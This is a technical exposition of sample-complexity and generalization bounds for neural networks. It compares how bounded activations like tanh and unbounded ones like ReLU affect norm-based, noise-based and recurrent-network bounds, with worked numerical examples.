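Bartlett's intuition for the result can explain only the later layers. The intuition is that a network with small weights uses only the nearly linear part of the sigmoid and so behaves like a linear network. But the first layer's weights can be arbitrarily large here, and units with large weights are far from linear.

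Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2000) improved Bartlett's bounds using tools from the theory of random processes. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Generalization bounds for neural networks* give a short proof with a milder dependence on depth, using Rademacher complexity instead of covers. A contraction inequality like Talagrand's removes the top layer's activation and introduces a factor of 2K, where K is the activation's Lipschitz constant. If the absolute weights in a weighted sum add up to at most A, the sum can match random signs at most A times as well as the best single function in it. Each layer therefore multiplies the complexity by 2KA, and the exponent of 2KA grows only linearly with depth.

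The table compares the two methods for A = 2 and K = 1, again with c = 1. It shows only the factor by which the weight limits increase the number of examples. For the second method, this factor is the square of the one in the complexity.

| Layers of units | Repeated use of Maurey's lemma | Removing one layer at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 64 | 256 |
| 5 | About 1 million | 65,536 |
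| 10 | About 10²⁷ | About 7 × 10¹⁰ |

The notes assume that σ(0) = 0 and that σ stays between −1 and 1 in every layer. In the second proof, however, the steps that remove a layer use only the Lipschitz constant of σ and the fact that σ(0) = 0, so they also work for ReLU. The proof uses the bounded range only to keep the squared loss below 4, and clipping the final output would do this equally well.

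A class of simple functions remains at the bottom, such as units that output −1 or 1. Its complexity is about √(n/m), whatever the weights. If these units were ReLUs with unlimited weights, the complexity would be infinite. Only the layer whose incoming weights have no limit therefore needs a bounded range, and the layers above it could use ReLU.

### Why free hidden weights are impossible with ReLU

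A small example shows how the one-hidden-layer result fails for ReLU. The network

f(x) = −max(0, 1) + 2 · max(0, x) − 4 · max(0, x − 1)

has three hidden units, the first of which receives only a bias of 1. Its outputs at x = 0, 1 and 2 are −1, 1 and −1, and its absolute output weights add up to 7. Suppose that we allow a sum of only A = 0.07. We can then multiply all hidden weights and biases by 100 and divide the output weights by 100. The new network meets the limit and computes exactly the same function.

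With clipped ReLU, no hidden unit can exceed 1, so the output cannot exceed 0.07, whatever the hidden weights are. The dimension is therefore 0 at every margin above 0.07.

For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, unlimited hidden weights and absolute output weights that add up to at most A, the class has the same fat-shattering dimension at every margin and for every positive A. Multiplying the hidden weights and biases by a positive number c multiplies the output by c, so the class contains c · f whenever it contains f. If the class can produce every pattern of "above" and "below" on some points with margin γ, it can therefore do the same with margin cγ when we multiply the thresholds by c. The dimension doesn't depend on A because larger hidden weights can make up for a smaller limit on the output weights.

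For a fixed number of hidden units, the dimension is still finite, but limiting the output weights doesn't reduce it. With unlimited hidden units, the dimension is infinite, since a ReLU network with m hidden units can take any values at m points on a line. In Bartlett's proof, the hidden units still have a dimension of about n, but they have no finite range M, so the number of functions required for Maurey's lemma is unbounded.

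Anthony and Bartlett show that, for functions with values between 0 and 1, learning is possible if and only if the fat-shattering dimension is finite at every margin. The ReLU networks still have infinite dimension at margins up to ½ after their outputs are clipped to this interval. A better proof therefore could not remove the problem, because no fixed number of examples lets a learning algorithm guarantee a small excess loss for every data distribution.

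The failure also occurs with softplus, which is smooth and not positively homogeneous. When softplus replaces ReLU, the network with the rescaled weights has outputs within 0.03 of −1, 1 and −1 at the three points, and a larger factor brings them closer. Positive homogeneity makes the ReLU calculation exact, but the failure must come from the unbounded range.

Limiting the hidden weights, for example through the path norm, restores a bound for ReLU networks. With ReLU, the path norm equals the norm that Nakhleh and Nowak (2026) construct from repeated weighted sums in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*. Their norm also covers tanh, but there it increases when the input of a hidden unit is scaled up, so it doesn't leave the hidden weights unrestricted as Bartlett's result does.

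### Adding noise between the layers

Even with bounded units, the bounds above require limits on the size of the weights in every layer but the first. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani (2022), in *Benefits of Additive Noise in Composing Classes with Bounded Capacity*, remove all limits on the size of the weights by adding random noise to the output of each layer. Their bound still depends on the number of weights.

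The noise solves a problem with composition. Two classes of functions can each have a small cover even when the class formed by applying a function from the first and then one from the second does not. For example, suppose the first class multiplies numbers between 0 and 1 by a factor w between 0 and 1, and the second contains only the function 1/y. The first class has a cover of about 2/ε² functions and the second needs just one, but the composed functions 1/(wx) have no finite cover because they grow without limit as w approaches 0. A steep layer in a neural network causes a similar but smaller problem. The layer-swapping inequality avoids the problem by using a weight-dependent limit on how much each layer can stretch distances.

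Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani instead add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every unit's output and average over the noise to get the network's prediction. They compare the distributions of noisy outputs using the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If a layer's output moves by a distance r, the distribution of its noisy output moves by at most r/(2s) in total variation. Later layers cannot increase the total variation distance, however large their weights, because processing two random quantities in the same way never makes them easier to tell apart.

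If r = 0.001 and s = 0.05, the total variation distance is at most 0.01, so the average of a final output between 0 and 1 changes by at most 0.01. Without noise, a weight of one million in the next layer could turn the same shift into a jump from almost 0 to almost 1. The noise makes the errors from different layers add instead of multiply.

It remains to cover a single noisy layer. For a sigmoid layer with d inputs and p outputs, also with noise on its inputs, Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani prove that the covering number at total variation distance ε is, in slightly simplified form, at most

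( 30 · d^(5/2) · [ln(5d/(εs))]^(3/2) / (ε^(3/2) · s²) )^(p(d+1)).

The bound on the cover's size does not depend on the magnitude of the weights. Its exponent is roughly the number of weights, so for a deep network the logarithm of the cover's size is again a sum over all weights. Halving the noise adds only about 1.4 per weight to this logarithm.

The proof works for any activation that is bounded, monotone and Lipschitz. The bounded range allows a finite cover even though the weights can be arbitrarily large. Consider two sigmoid units whose weight vectors point in the same direction, one with length 1,000 and the other twice as long. If the inputs carry noise with s = 0.1, the weighted input of the first unit has a standard deviation of 100. The sigmoid is within 0.01 of 0 or 1 whenever its input is more than about 4.6 from zero, so the outputs of the two units differ by more than 0.01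 with a probability of less than 4%. For long weight vectors, the cover therefore only needs to include the directions. With ReLU, the second unit's output is always twice the first's, so the cover would also have to include the lengths, which have no upper limit.

The bounded range also keeps the next layer's inputs within a known region, apart from the noise, which the proof uses to approximate their distribution by a finite mixture of Gaussians. Because the outputs are bounded, a small total variation distance implies a small change in the average output. If an output could be arbitrarily large, even a very unlikely event could change its average by any amount.

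### A comparison on handwritten digits

Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani compared their bound with four others on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained sigmoid networks with two to five hidden layers of 250 units, and networks with three hidden layers of 64 to 1,500 units. They estimated how many examples each bound would need to give a nontrivial limit on the error, treating the training set as if it were repeated many times.

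Their own bound needed the fewest examples at every depth and width they tried. The worst was a norm-based bound from Anthony and Bartlett's book, which resembles Bartlett's result for deep networks. It contains the factor (2V)^(T(T+1)) for T layers of units, where V is the largest sum of absolute weights entering any unit. In the network with three hidden layers of 1,500 units, this factor was about 10⁵³, so V was about 220. Bounds based on the number of parameters did better than this one and the spectral-norm bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, even though the network has about 5.7 million weights. Removing the width from a bound helps little if the sums of weights that replace it are large. But all these networks had at least two hidden layers, so the experiment did not test Bartlett's stronger result for one hidden layer.

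Part of the new bound's advantage comes from how it handles multiple outputs, not from noise. The parameter-counting bounds in the comparison apply to networks with one output, so Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani cover the ten outputs separately, which multiplies the logarithm of the cover's size by about 10. Their own method handles all the outputs together.

The amount of noise has little effect on the bound because it enters only through a logarithm. Noise with a standard deviation s of 10⁻²⁴⁰ was enough to beat the other bounds, though it would not change a typical output in ordinary computer arithmetic. For the network with three hidden layers of 250 units, the formula requires only about twenty times as many examples at s = 10⁻²⁴⁰ as at s = 0.05. Even at s = 0.2, accuracy on training and test images was almost the same as without noise. The gap between training and test error was 0.018 without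 noise and 0.013 at s = 0.3.

All the bounds were still vacuous at the real sample size of 59,000 training examples. For the network with three hidden layers of 250 units and s = 0.05, the formula requires about 43 billion examples even if the training loss is zero.

*On the Role of Noise in the Sample Complexity of Learning* (Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani, 2023) extends the method to recurrent networks, which apply the same function at every step of a sequence. With w weights and sequences of length T, about w · ln(T/s) examples are enough for the noisy network, while learning without noise takes a number at least proportional to w · T. Because every step uses the same function, a cover of that function at distance ε/T gives a cover of the whole network at distance ε, and the finer distance increases the number of examples only logarithmically. This proof also relies on a bounded activation,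 and the paper leaves open whether a similar result holds for ReLU.

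## How much does boundedness matter in recurrent networks?

A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and keeps a running summary of it, called the hidden state. In the simplest kind, the hidden state after step t is

hₜ = σ(U hₜ₋₁ + W xₜ),

where xₜ is the t-th input, h₀ = 0, and the output is V hₜ. The matrices U, W and V stay the same at every step. In a feed-forward network, layers with small norms can offset a layer with a large one, but here the same matrix U acts at every step, so a norm above 1 compounds over the whole sequence. If capping the hidden values helps anywhere, it should help here.

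### Two limits on the hidden state

Let u be the spectral norm of U. Suppose that W has spectral norm 1, that no input is longer than 1, and that σ has Lipschitz constant 1 and value 0 at 0. Then ‖hₜ‖ is at most u‖hₜ₋₁‖ + 1, and repeating this step gives

‖hₜ‖ ≤ Sₜ, with Sₜ = 1 + u + u² + … + uᵗ⁻¹.

For u other than 1, the sum equals (uᵗ − 1)/(u − 1). ReLU and tanh both satisfy this limit. With d hidden units, tanh also keeps the length of the hidden state below √d.

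For u = 1.2, 50 steps and 64 units, the limit on the length of the hidden state is S₅₀ ≈ 45,500 with ReLU and √64 = 8 with an activation whose values lie between −1 and 1. A ReLU network reaches its limit if the recurrent weight matrix U is 1.2 times the identity, the input weight matrix W is the identity and every coordinate of every input is ⅛. With the same weights and inputs, the hidden state of a network with ReLU clipped at 1 has length exactly 8 from the sixth step on, and that of a tanh network levels off at about 6.3.

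The gap is much smaller when u is at most 1. For u = 1, the sum is 50. For u = 0.8, it never exceeds 5, so the cap of 8 has no effect. The first input's effect also fades quickly when u = 0.8, and it can change the hidden state at step 50 by at most 0.8⁴⁹, or about 0.00002.

### Early weights still affect late states

The cap has much less effect on the network's sensitivity to its weights. As in the layer-swapping inequality, a change in the weights at one step passes through all the later steps. A small change in W changes the weighted input at every step, and U can then stretch each of these changes by a factor of u per remaining step. The total is at most Sₜ times the change in W. This limit does not depend on the length of the hidden state, so it is the same for ReLU and tanh.

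Changing U alters each step in proportion to the previous hidden state, so the cap on the hidden state does help. However, it doesn't remove the powers of u. The table shows the limits for the example.

| Limit at step 50 | ReLU | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the hidden state | 45,500 | 8 |
| Sensitivity to U | 1,670,000 | 198,000 |
| Sensitivity to W | 45,500 | 45,500 |

The bounded range shortens the longest possible hidden state by a factor of about 5,700 but reduces the sensitivity to U by a factor of only 8.

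A network with a single tanh unit can show this sensitivity. Suppose the recurrent weight is 1.2 and the input is 1 at the first step and 0 afterwards. The hidden state at step 50 is about 0.50 if the input weight is 0.0001, and about −0.50 if it is −0.0001. The two weights differ by 0.0002, and the resulting states differ by about 5,000 times as much. With a ReLU unit, the state is 0 for the negative weight and 0.76 for the positive one, so the effect is slightly smaller.

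In the earlier tanh example, the state levels off at 6.3, where each step multiplies a small change by only about 0.45. But a bound for the whole class must also cover networks whose states stay near zero.

### A bound that grows slowly with the sequence

Chen, Li and Zhao (2019), in *On Generalization Bounds of a Family of Recurrent Neural Networks*, used the cap on the hidden state to avoid exponential growth in t. Their main result concerns classification with a margin γ. It uses the ramp loss, which is 0 if the score of the correct class exceeds every other score by at least γ, 1 if another class has a higher score, and in between otherwise. For inputs of length at most 1 and a hidden layer at least as wide as the input and output, the main term of their bound is, up to a constant,

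d · ‖V‖ · min(√d, ‖W‖Sₜ) · √( ln(t · Sₜ · √(dm)) ) / (γ√m),

where m is the number of training sequences. The quantity Sₜ appears twice, but the minimum caps it at √d outside the logarithm. Inside the logarithm it remains uncapped. For u above 1, ln Sₜ grows in proportion to t, so the square root contributes a factor of √t.

Chen and colleagues compare this with an earlier bound by Zhang, Lei and Dhillon (2018), which doesn't use the cap. The table leaves out the common factor 1/(γ√m), logarithms, and the norms of V and W.

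| Norm of U | Chen and colleagues | Zhang, Lei and Dhillon |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | d | d · t² |
| Equal to 1 | d · t | d · t² |
| Above 1 | √(d³ · t) | d · t² · uᵗ |

At norm 1, d · √d can also replace d · t in the formula, and it is smaller once t exceeds √d. In the example with u = 1.2, with γ and all constants set to 1, the newer bound falls below 1 at about 13 million sequences, and the older one at about 2 × 10¹⁸.

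Norms above 1 occur in practice. Chen and colleagues trained a tanh network with 128 hidden units on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, using sequences of 56 words. The trained matrix U had spectral norm 2.68. If U had that norm and W had norm 1, the limit on a ReLU network's hidden state would be about 6 × 10²³, compared with 11.3 for tanh.

The same work covers networks with gates, which are sigmoid units that control how much of the old state to keep. In a minimal gated unit, the new state is (1 − r) times the old state plus r times a tanh term, where r is the gate's output and the tanh term takes the old state multiplied by r as input. If every gate outputs ½, the growth factor is ½ + u/4. When the recurrent matrix has norm u = 1.2, this factor is 0.8, so the state does not grow exponentially even though the norm is above 1. The bounded range helps even without the cap of √d,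 because the gate's output multiplies the state and never exceeds 1. The bound still contains a second growth factor, inside the logarithm, that can be larger than 1.

### Does the polynomial bound need tanh?

The proof by Chen and colleagues first limits how far the output moves when the weights move, then covers the three weight matrices, and finally applies Dudley's integral. The logarithm of the covering number at distance ε is at most

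3d² · ln(1 + C · t · Sₜ/ε),

where C combines the norms and a factor of √d. This cover works equally well for ReLU because its proof uses only the Lipschitz constant and the value at zero. The bounded range enters only in Dudley's integral, which runs up to the size of the largest output. That size is at most ‖V‖√d for tanh, but can be as large as ‖V‖‖W‖Sₜ for ReLU.

However, the ramp loss never exceeds 1 for any output, so applying Dudley's integral to the losses rather than the outputs would fix its upper end for every activation. The cover of the outputs gives a cover of the losses, with the margin γ inside the logarithm. For a fixed u above 1, the resulting bound grows like d√t/√m, apart from other logarithms, for both ReLU and tanh. In the example, with the same simplifications as before, the bound falls below 1 at about 205,000 sequences. A bounded hidden state is one way to avoid exponential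 growth in a parameter-counting bound, but a bounded loss also avoids it and gives a better result.

Bounds that replace the parameter count with norms keep more of the exponential growth. Chen and colleagues also give a bound based on Frobenius norms, which contains

min(√d, ‖W‖Sₜ) · Sₜ.

The first factor limits the hidden state and the second limits the sensitivity to the weights. In the example, their product is about 364,000 with the cap and 2 billion without it. The cap removes only one of the two exponential factors, so this bound still grows exponentially in t for a tanh network. *Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics and Koopman operators* (2025) likewise finds that the Rademacher complexity "grows massively with longer time horizons" for ReLU networks that predict many steps ahead by feeding each prediction back in.

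### Separate results for ReLU and tanh

Cheng, Huang and Ma (2024), in *Generalization and Risk Bounds for Recurrent Neural Networks*, state one theorem for activations that may be unbounded and a corollary for bounded ones. In the theorem, the Rademacher complexity is at most a constant times

d · √(ln d) · G · ln(m‖V‖‖W‖X · Sₜ) / m, with G = ‖V‖ · ‖W‖X · Sₜ · max(1, ‖U‖ · R),

for a loss with Lipschitz constant 1. In these formulas, the double bars stand for Frobenius norms, X is the Frobenius norm of the inputs at one step, and R is roughly t/u when u is above 1 and t is large. The corollary replaces ‖W‖X · Sₜ with √(md) wherever that is smaller.

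The factor √(md) bounds the hidden states of all m sequences stacked into one matrix. Similarly, X is √m if every input has length 1. The paper gives the rate as ln(m)/m, but with these values it is about ln(m)/√m. If W has Frobenius norm 1, the corollary's bound is smaller by a factor of Sₜ/√d, which is about 5,700 in the example. The remaining bound grows roughly like t instead of uᵗ.

The proof of the corollary has a gap. It caps the length of the hidden state and omits the rest as similar to the proof of the theorem. But the theorem's cover also depends on the sensitivity to W, which contains Sₜ and does not involve the hidden state, so capping the state leaves an exponential factor in the cover. The written proof therefore does not establish a polynomial bound for tanh networks, although the parameter-counting argument above shows that they can have one.

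Cheng and colleagues describe their result as having one factor of uᵗ fewer than the bound of Chen and colleagues, but they are comparing it with the Frobenius-norm bound. The main bound of Chen and colleagues also has no factor of uᵗ and grows only like √t.

### What the measured bounds compare

Cheng and colleagues evaluated the formulas on trained networks with 32, 64 or 128 hidden units. They trained ReLU and tanh networks on sequences of 10 to 40 words from the Penn Treebank, a collection of Wall Street Journal text with 929,000 training words. They also tested tanh networks on 20-word sequences from two other English text datasets, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and Stanford Natural Language Inference.

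For tanh, the Frobenius-norm bound of Chen and colleagues was on average 13.8% larger than the new bound over the three datasets. Chen and colleagues' bound does not apply to ReLU. For ReLU, the bound of Zhang, Lei and Dhillon was on average 3.0% larger than the new bound.

The next table gives the Penn Treebank results for 64 hidden units. The last two columns give the values of Zhang, Lei and Dhillon's formula for both kinds of network. This formula does not use the range of the activation.

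| Steps | New bound, ReLU | New bound, tanh | Older bound, ReLU | Older bound, tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.48 | 8.71 | 16.07 | 12.71 |
| 20 | 19.93 | 9.12 | 20.45 | 13.52 |
| 30 | 14.34 | 9.37 | 14.75 | 13.64 |
| 40 | 14.93 | 9.54 | 15.38 | 13.76 |

The tanh figures are lower and steadier, which Cheng and colleagues take as support for their theory. Over all twelve Penn Treebank settings, the new bounds average 17.2 for ReLU and 9.2 for tanh, a difference of 8.0. The older formula, which does not use the bounded range, still gives 17.7 and 13.6, a difference of 4.0. About half of the difference between ReLU and tanh therefore comes from the trained weights.

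The ReLU figures also decrease from 20 to 30 steps, although the formula would increase if the norms stayed the same. The networks trained on different sequence lengths must therefore have had different norms, so the table does not show how the ReLU bound grows with t alone.

The paper does not state the scale of these figures. They are probably natural logarithms, judging by the size of the factors in the formulas. In that case, the average difference of 8.0 corresponds to a factor of about 3,000, and the percentages compare logarithms rather than bounds. Either way, the bounds are vacuous because they exceed 1, the maximum ramp loss.

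### Limits that a bounded state cannot remove

Some dependence on the sequence length is unavoidable even for bounded activations. For sigmoid networks without noise, Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani prove a lower bound on the sample size that is proportional to the number of weights times the sequence length. The bound holds for at least three steps and 19 weights, uses the ramp loss, and puts no limit on the size of the weights. The parameter-counting bound for ReLU above gives a sample size that also grows like the number of weights times the length, but it requires a limit on the norms.

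*When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) controls the size of the hidden state and its sensitivity to the previous state separately. At each step, a ReLU network computes a correction to the hidden state. If the new state is longer than a fixed limit, the recurrent network shortens it to that limit. The correction must also change by at most 1/N times the change in the previous state, where N is the sequence length. One step can then stretch a difference between two states by a factor of at most 1 + 1/N, and N steps by a factor of less than e, or about 2.72.

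With both restrictions, the number of examples needed for one family of tasks grows only as a power of ln N. In these tasks, every output depends on the same few elements of the sequence, whose positions vary from one sequence to the next. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues note that without the 1/N limit, current proof techniques would require a number of examples linear in N, even with a bounded hidden state. The limit is severe, but these tasks do not need a strong response to the previous state, because the network in the proof adds up corrections that depend only on the inputs.

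A bounded state can also make a task harder to represent. If each output depends on a different element of the sequence, the state may have to store information about all N elements. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues prove that a network with a bounded state must then grow in width almost linearly with N, unless the weights that read the state are exponentially large. The norm of those weights must also grow roughly like √N, unless the width is exponentially large.

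ReLU networks without a cap can sometimes learn from a manageable number of examples even when the norm exceeds 1. Allen-Zhu and Li (2019), in *Can SGD Learn Recurrent Neural Networks with Provable Generalization?*, note that under standard random initialization, one recurrent step with ReLU can stretch a vector by a factor of about √2, which would compound to a factor of about 34 million over 50 steps. They still prove that stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each randomly chosen example, can train such a network to predict sums of smooth functions of earlier inputs. For polynomials of fixed degree, the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with the sequence length. This guarantee applies to the networks that training finds from a random start, whereas the bounds above cover every network within the norm limits.

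## What do bounds for ReLU networks use in place of a bounded range?

The output of a ReLU unit has no upper limit, so a norm-based bound for ReLU networks must limit the weights in every layer. Positive homogeneity makes this easier, because scaling up the weights in one layer has the same effect as scaling up the weights in another. A proof can therefore move the scale of all the weights into a single layer and measure it there.

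### Moving the weights to the output

Take a network with one hidden layer and no biases,

f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · max(0, wⱼ·x),

where wⱼ holds the incoming weights of hidden unit j and vⱼ is its output weight. Let rⱼ be the sum of the absolute values of the weights in wⱼ. If we divide wⱼ by rⱼ and multiply vⱼ by rⱼ, the function stays the same. The absolute incoming weights of every hidden unit now add up to 1, and the absolute output weights add up to Σⱼ |vⱼ|rⱼ. This sum is the path norm, because |vⱼ|rⱼ is the total over all paths that pass through unit j.

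In the earlier example with one input, incoming weights 2 and −1 and outgoing weights 3 and 4, the rescaling gives

3 · max(0, 2x) + 4 · max(0, −x) = 6 · max(0, x) + 4 · max(0, −x).

The output weights on the right add up to 10, which is the path norm.

After rescaling, the ReLU units have the bounded range that Bartlett's 1996 proof needs. If no input coordinate exceeds 1 in absolute value, every unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the limit on the inputs replaces the limit on the activation. By Maurey's lemma, k units then approximate the network to within 10/√k, so 400 units are enough for an error of 0.5, however wide the network is. The path norm also rules out the ReLU scaling counterexample, because multiplying the hidden weights by 100 and dividing the output weights by 100 leaves the path norm unchanged.

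The same rescaling works in deeper networks if we start at the first layer and move up. At each hidden unit, we divide the incoming weights by the sum of their absolute values and multiply the outgoing weights by the same sum. Every hidden unit then has absolute incoming weights that add up to 1, and the output unit's add up to the path norm. *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2015) proposed penalizing the path norm in training. It also proved that, over all the weights with which a layered ReLU network can represent a given function, the smallest path norm equals the smallest product of the layers' largest row sums. A row sum is the sum of the absolute weights that enter one unit.

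We can compute the path norm without listing the paths, which number about 10⁵³ in the image classifier ResNet18 according to *Path-conditioned training* (2026). In a fully connected network, we can replace every weight by its absolute value and feed in a vector of ones, and the output is this norm.

The path norm is also closely related to weight decay, the common practice of penalizing the sum of the squared weights. For a hidden unit with incoming weights of length a and output weight v, rescaling can reduce a² + v² to a minimum of 2a|v|. In the example, the squared weights add up to 30, and the best rescaling reduces this sum to 20, which is twice the path norm. Neyshabur and colleagues show that for one hidden layer, weight decay amounts to penalizing a path norm of this kind that uses the length of each incoming weight vector instead of its row sum.

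Rescaling a single unit does change other norms. If we multiply the first unit's incoming weight by 100 and divide its outgoing weight by 100, the product of the two layers' Frobenius norms rises from about 11 to 800, while the path norm stays at 10. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) describes the same problem for PAC-Bayes bounds, which measure how far a distribution over the trained weights is from a distribution fixed before training. Two sets of weights that compute the same function can give arbitrarily different bounds. The paper proposes comparing the distributions after converting the weights to a form based on paths and signs, which rescaling does not affect.

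The path norm also has a drawback. Neyshabur and colleagues note that copying a hidden unit once for each of its outgoing connections does not change the norm. A bound based on the path norm is therefore no smaller for a network that reuses a unit than for one with a separate copy for each use, although such reuse is often thought to be a main advantage of depth.

### Removing one layer at a time

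Neyshabur and colleagues bound the Rademacher complexity by removing layers from the top, a method called peeling. The bound applies to the class of all ReLU networks with n weight matrices in which the j-th matrix has Frobenius norm at most Mⱼ, on inputs of length at most X.

With the random signs and lower layers fixed, the best output weights point in the direction of the signed sum of the last hidden vectors, so maximizing over the top matrix gives Mₙ times the length of that sum. Each hidden unit supplies one coordinate of the sum, which by positive homogeneity is proportional to the length of the unit's incoming weight vector. The sum is therefore longest when the unit with the best direction has a weight vector of length Mₙ₋₁ and all other units in the layer have zero weights. The layer then acts like a single unit, and a contraction inequality removes its ReLU.

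This last step costs a factor of 2. Talagrand's lemma in its simple form limits the largest signed sum, but a length involves an absolute value. A ReLU unit cannot reverse the sign of its output, so the largest positive sum and the largest negative sum may come from different functions. The proof bounds the two cases separately and adds them. After n − 1 hidden layers, the result is

complexity ≤ 2ⁿ⁻¹ · M₁ · … · Mₙ · X/√m,

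where m is the number of examples. The width does not appear. With ten matrices, however, the factor of 2ⁿ⁻¹ is 512 even if every norm is 1.

Neyshabur and colleagues avoid the factor for activations with σ(−z) = −σ(z), such as tanh, when the row sums are limited. Negating a unit's incoming weights then negates its output, so the largest signed sum and the largest absolute sum are equal. This argument doesn't depend on the range of tanh. It also applies to the inverse hyperbolic sine, which is unbounded, but not to clipped ReLU, which is bounded and lacks the symmetry.

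For ReLU, a more careful contraction at each layer would not be enough. Neyshabur and colleagues consider two functions with values (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) on three inputs. Half their difference is (½, −½, 0), which ReLU turns into (½, 0, 0). Adding this function to the averages of the original two raises the Rademacher complexity by a factor of 13/12. A proof that uses only the complexity of one layer to bound that of the next must therefore allow for growth at every layer.

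### Paying for depth inside a logarithm

Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, keep the factor of 2 but apply it to a different quantity. Let S be the largest signed sum over the class, so that the complexity is the expected value of S divided by m. For every λ > 0, Jensen's inequality gives

E[S] ≤ (1/λ) · ln E[exp(λS)].

The proof now peels the layers inside the exponential. Each layer still costs a factor of 2, but the factor multiplies the expected exponential rather than S itself. Once all the layers are gone, the bound is

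(1/λ) · ln( 2ⁿ · E[exp(λZ)] ) = (n · ln 2)/λ + (1/λ) · ln E[exp(λZ)],

where Z is the product P = M₁ · … · Mₙ times the length of the signed sum of the inputs. The logarithm has turned n doublings into a sum of n terms. This resembles the union bound, where the number of cases also enters only through its logarithm.

The average of Z is at most PX√m, and Z rarely lies far above its average, so the last term is at most PX√m + λP²X²m/2. A large λ makes the depth term small and this term large. With the best choice of λ, we get

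complexity ≤ P · X · (√(2n · ln 2) + 1)/√m.

For ten matrices, the depth factor is now 4.7 instead of 512. For two matrices, it is 2.7 instead of 2, so the older bound is slightly better for networks with one hidden layer.

This proof uses positive homogeneity to assign a layer's entire permitted norm to one unit, a step that fails for tanh. Suppose a layer receives the number 1 as input and the Frobenius norm of its weights may be at most 3. One unit with weight 3 and nine units with weight 1 both reach this limit. With ReLU, the output vector has length 3 in either case. With tanh, the length is 0.995 for the single unit and 2.28 for the nine units, because tanh flattens a large input more than several small ones. The bounded range is an obstacle to this proof, and the bound was at first easier to prove for ReLU than for tanh or the sigmoid.

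Golowich and colleagues have a second version that needs only a Lipschitz constant of 1 and σ(0) = 0. It limits the row sums instead of the Frobenius norms. The proof then follows the largest coordinate of the hidden vector instead of its length, and the largest coordinate always belongs to a single unit. If the row sums in layer j are at most Rⱼ and the inputs have q coordinates between −1 and 1, then

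complexity ≤ 2 · R₁ · … · Rₙ · √(n + 1 + ln q)/√m.

The bound based on the product of row sums holds for ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid minus ½. For ReLU alone, we can first rescale the layers to move all the weight into the output layer, which replaces the product with the path norm.

*Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) later gave a bound for general Lipschitz activations that act on each coordinate, using the Frobenius norm of the first weight matrix and the spectral norms of the others. The proof builds on a result for linear predictors with several outputs. For these predictors, about 2 to the power B²/ε² examples are enough regardless of the predictor's size, where B is the limit on the norm and ε is the accuracy. If B = 2 and we ignore constants and logarithms, this is about 65,000 examples for ε = 0.5 and 2⁴⁰⁰ for ε = 0.1. A matching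 lower bound shows that this exponential growth is unavoidable for the linear class.

### Can the depth factor disappear?

Golowich and colleagues consider the extreme case of networks with a single unit in each layer. Because a positive weight can be factored out of a ReLU, such a network computes the same function as one ReLU unit whose weight vector has length equal to the product of all the norms, so its complexity cannot depend on depth. A chain of tanh units does not reduce to a single unit in this way.

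For general ReLU networks, Golowich and colleagues use the ratio of Frobenius norm to spectral norm in each layer. This ratio is at least 1, and equals 1 only for a matrix of rank one, which sends every input to a multiple of one fixed vector. If the product of the Frobenius norms is at most R and the product of the spectral norms is at least Γ, the product of the ratios is at most R/Γ, so a deep network must have at least one layer with a ratio near 1. For example, if R/Γ = 100, at least one of the first 1,000 layers scales every vector perpendicular to its top singular direction by at most 10% of the layer's spectral norm.

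Replacing that layer by a rank-one matrix changes the network's output only slightly. All the information then passes through a single number at that point, and everything above is a Lipschitz function of one variable. Such functions have a small cover, however many layers compute them. For ReLU networks, this leads to a bound of about

R · X · √( ln(R/Γ) / √m ),

which does not contain the width or the depth.

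But the bound shrinks like m^(−1/4) instead of m^(−1/2). With R/Γ = 100 and a million examples, again ignoring constants and logarithms of m, it is smaller than the √n bound only for networks with more than about 4,600 layers. The condition on R is also severe because, as Golowich and colleagues point out, if every Frobenius norm is at least 2, the product of the norms alone is at least 2ⁿ.

*On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (2023) replaces √n with the square root of a sum over the layers. The terms shrink from layer to layer, and if they shrink fast enough, the depth factor stays bounded.

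### Covering whole matrices

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky use covers instead of peeling in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*. They bound the error rate of a classifier by the share of training examples with margin at most γ plus a term of about X · C/(γ√m), where

C = ‖W₁‖ · … · ‖Wₙ‖ · ( Σⱼ (ℓⱼ/‖Wⱼ‖)^(2/3) )^(3/2).

The double bars stand for spectral norms, and ℓⱼ is the sum of the lengths of the rows of Wⱼ. The spectral norm measures only the most a matrix can stretch a vector, so the last factor accounts for how many directions the matrix uses.

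The proof applies Maurey's lemma to the weight matrices. Every matrix is a weighted combination of matrices with a single nonzero entry, so an average of k such matrices can approximate it. k does not depend on the matrix's size, which enters the bound only through a logarithm. The length of the vectors entering the layer limits the approximation error, as the bounded range of the hidden units did in Bartlett's 1996 proof. For ReLU, this length is at most X times the product of the spectral norms of the layers below.

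The exponents 2/3 and 3/2 come from dividing the allowed error among the layers. A layer allowed more error needs a smaller cover, and the best division gives layer j a share proportional to (ℓⱼ/‖Wⱼ‖)^(2/3). Since ℓⱼ is never smaller than ‖Wⱼ‖, the correction is at least n^(3/2), or about 32 for ten layers.

This proof holds for every activation with a known Lipschitz constant and σ(0) = 0, and it doesn't require positive homogeneity. It therefore gives the same bound for a tanh network as for a ReLU network with the same weights.

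### The bounds for one small network

Consider a ReLU network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two units each, and one output. The rows of the first matrix are (3, 0) and (0, 4), the rows of the second are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the output weights are 1 and −1. The network computes

f(x) = 3 · max(0, x₁) − 4 · max(0, x₂).

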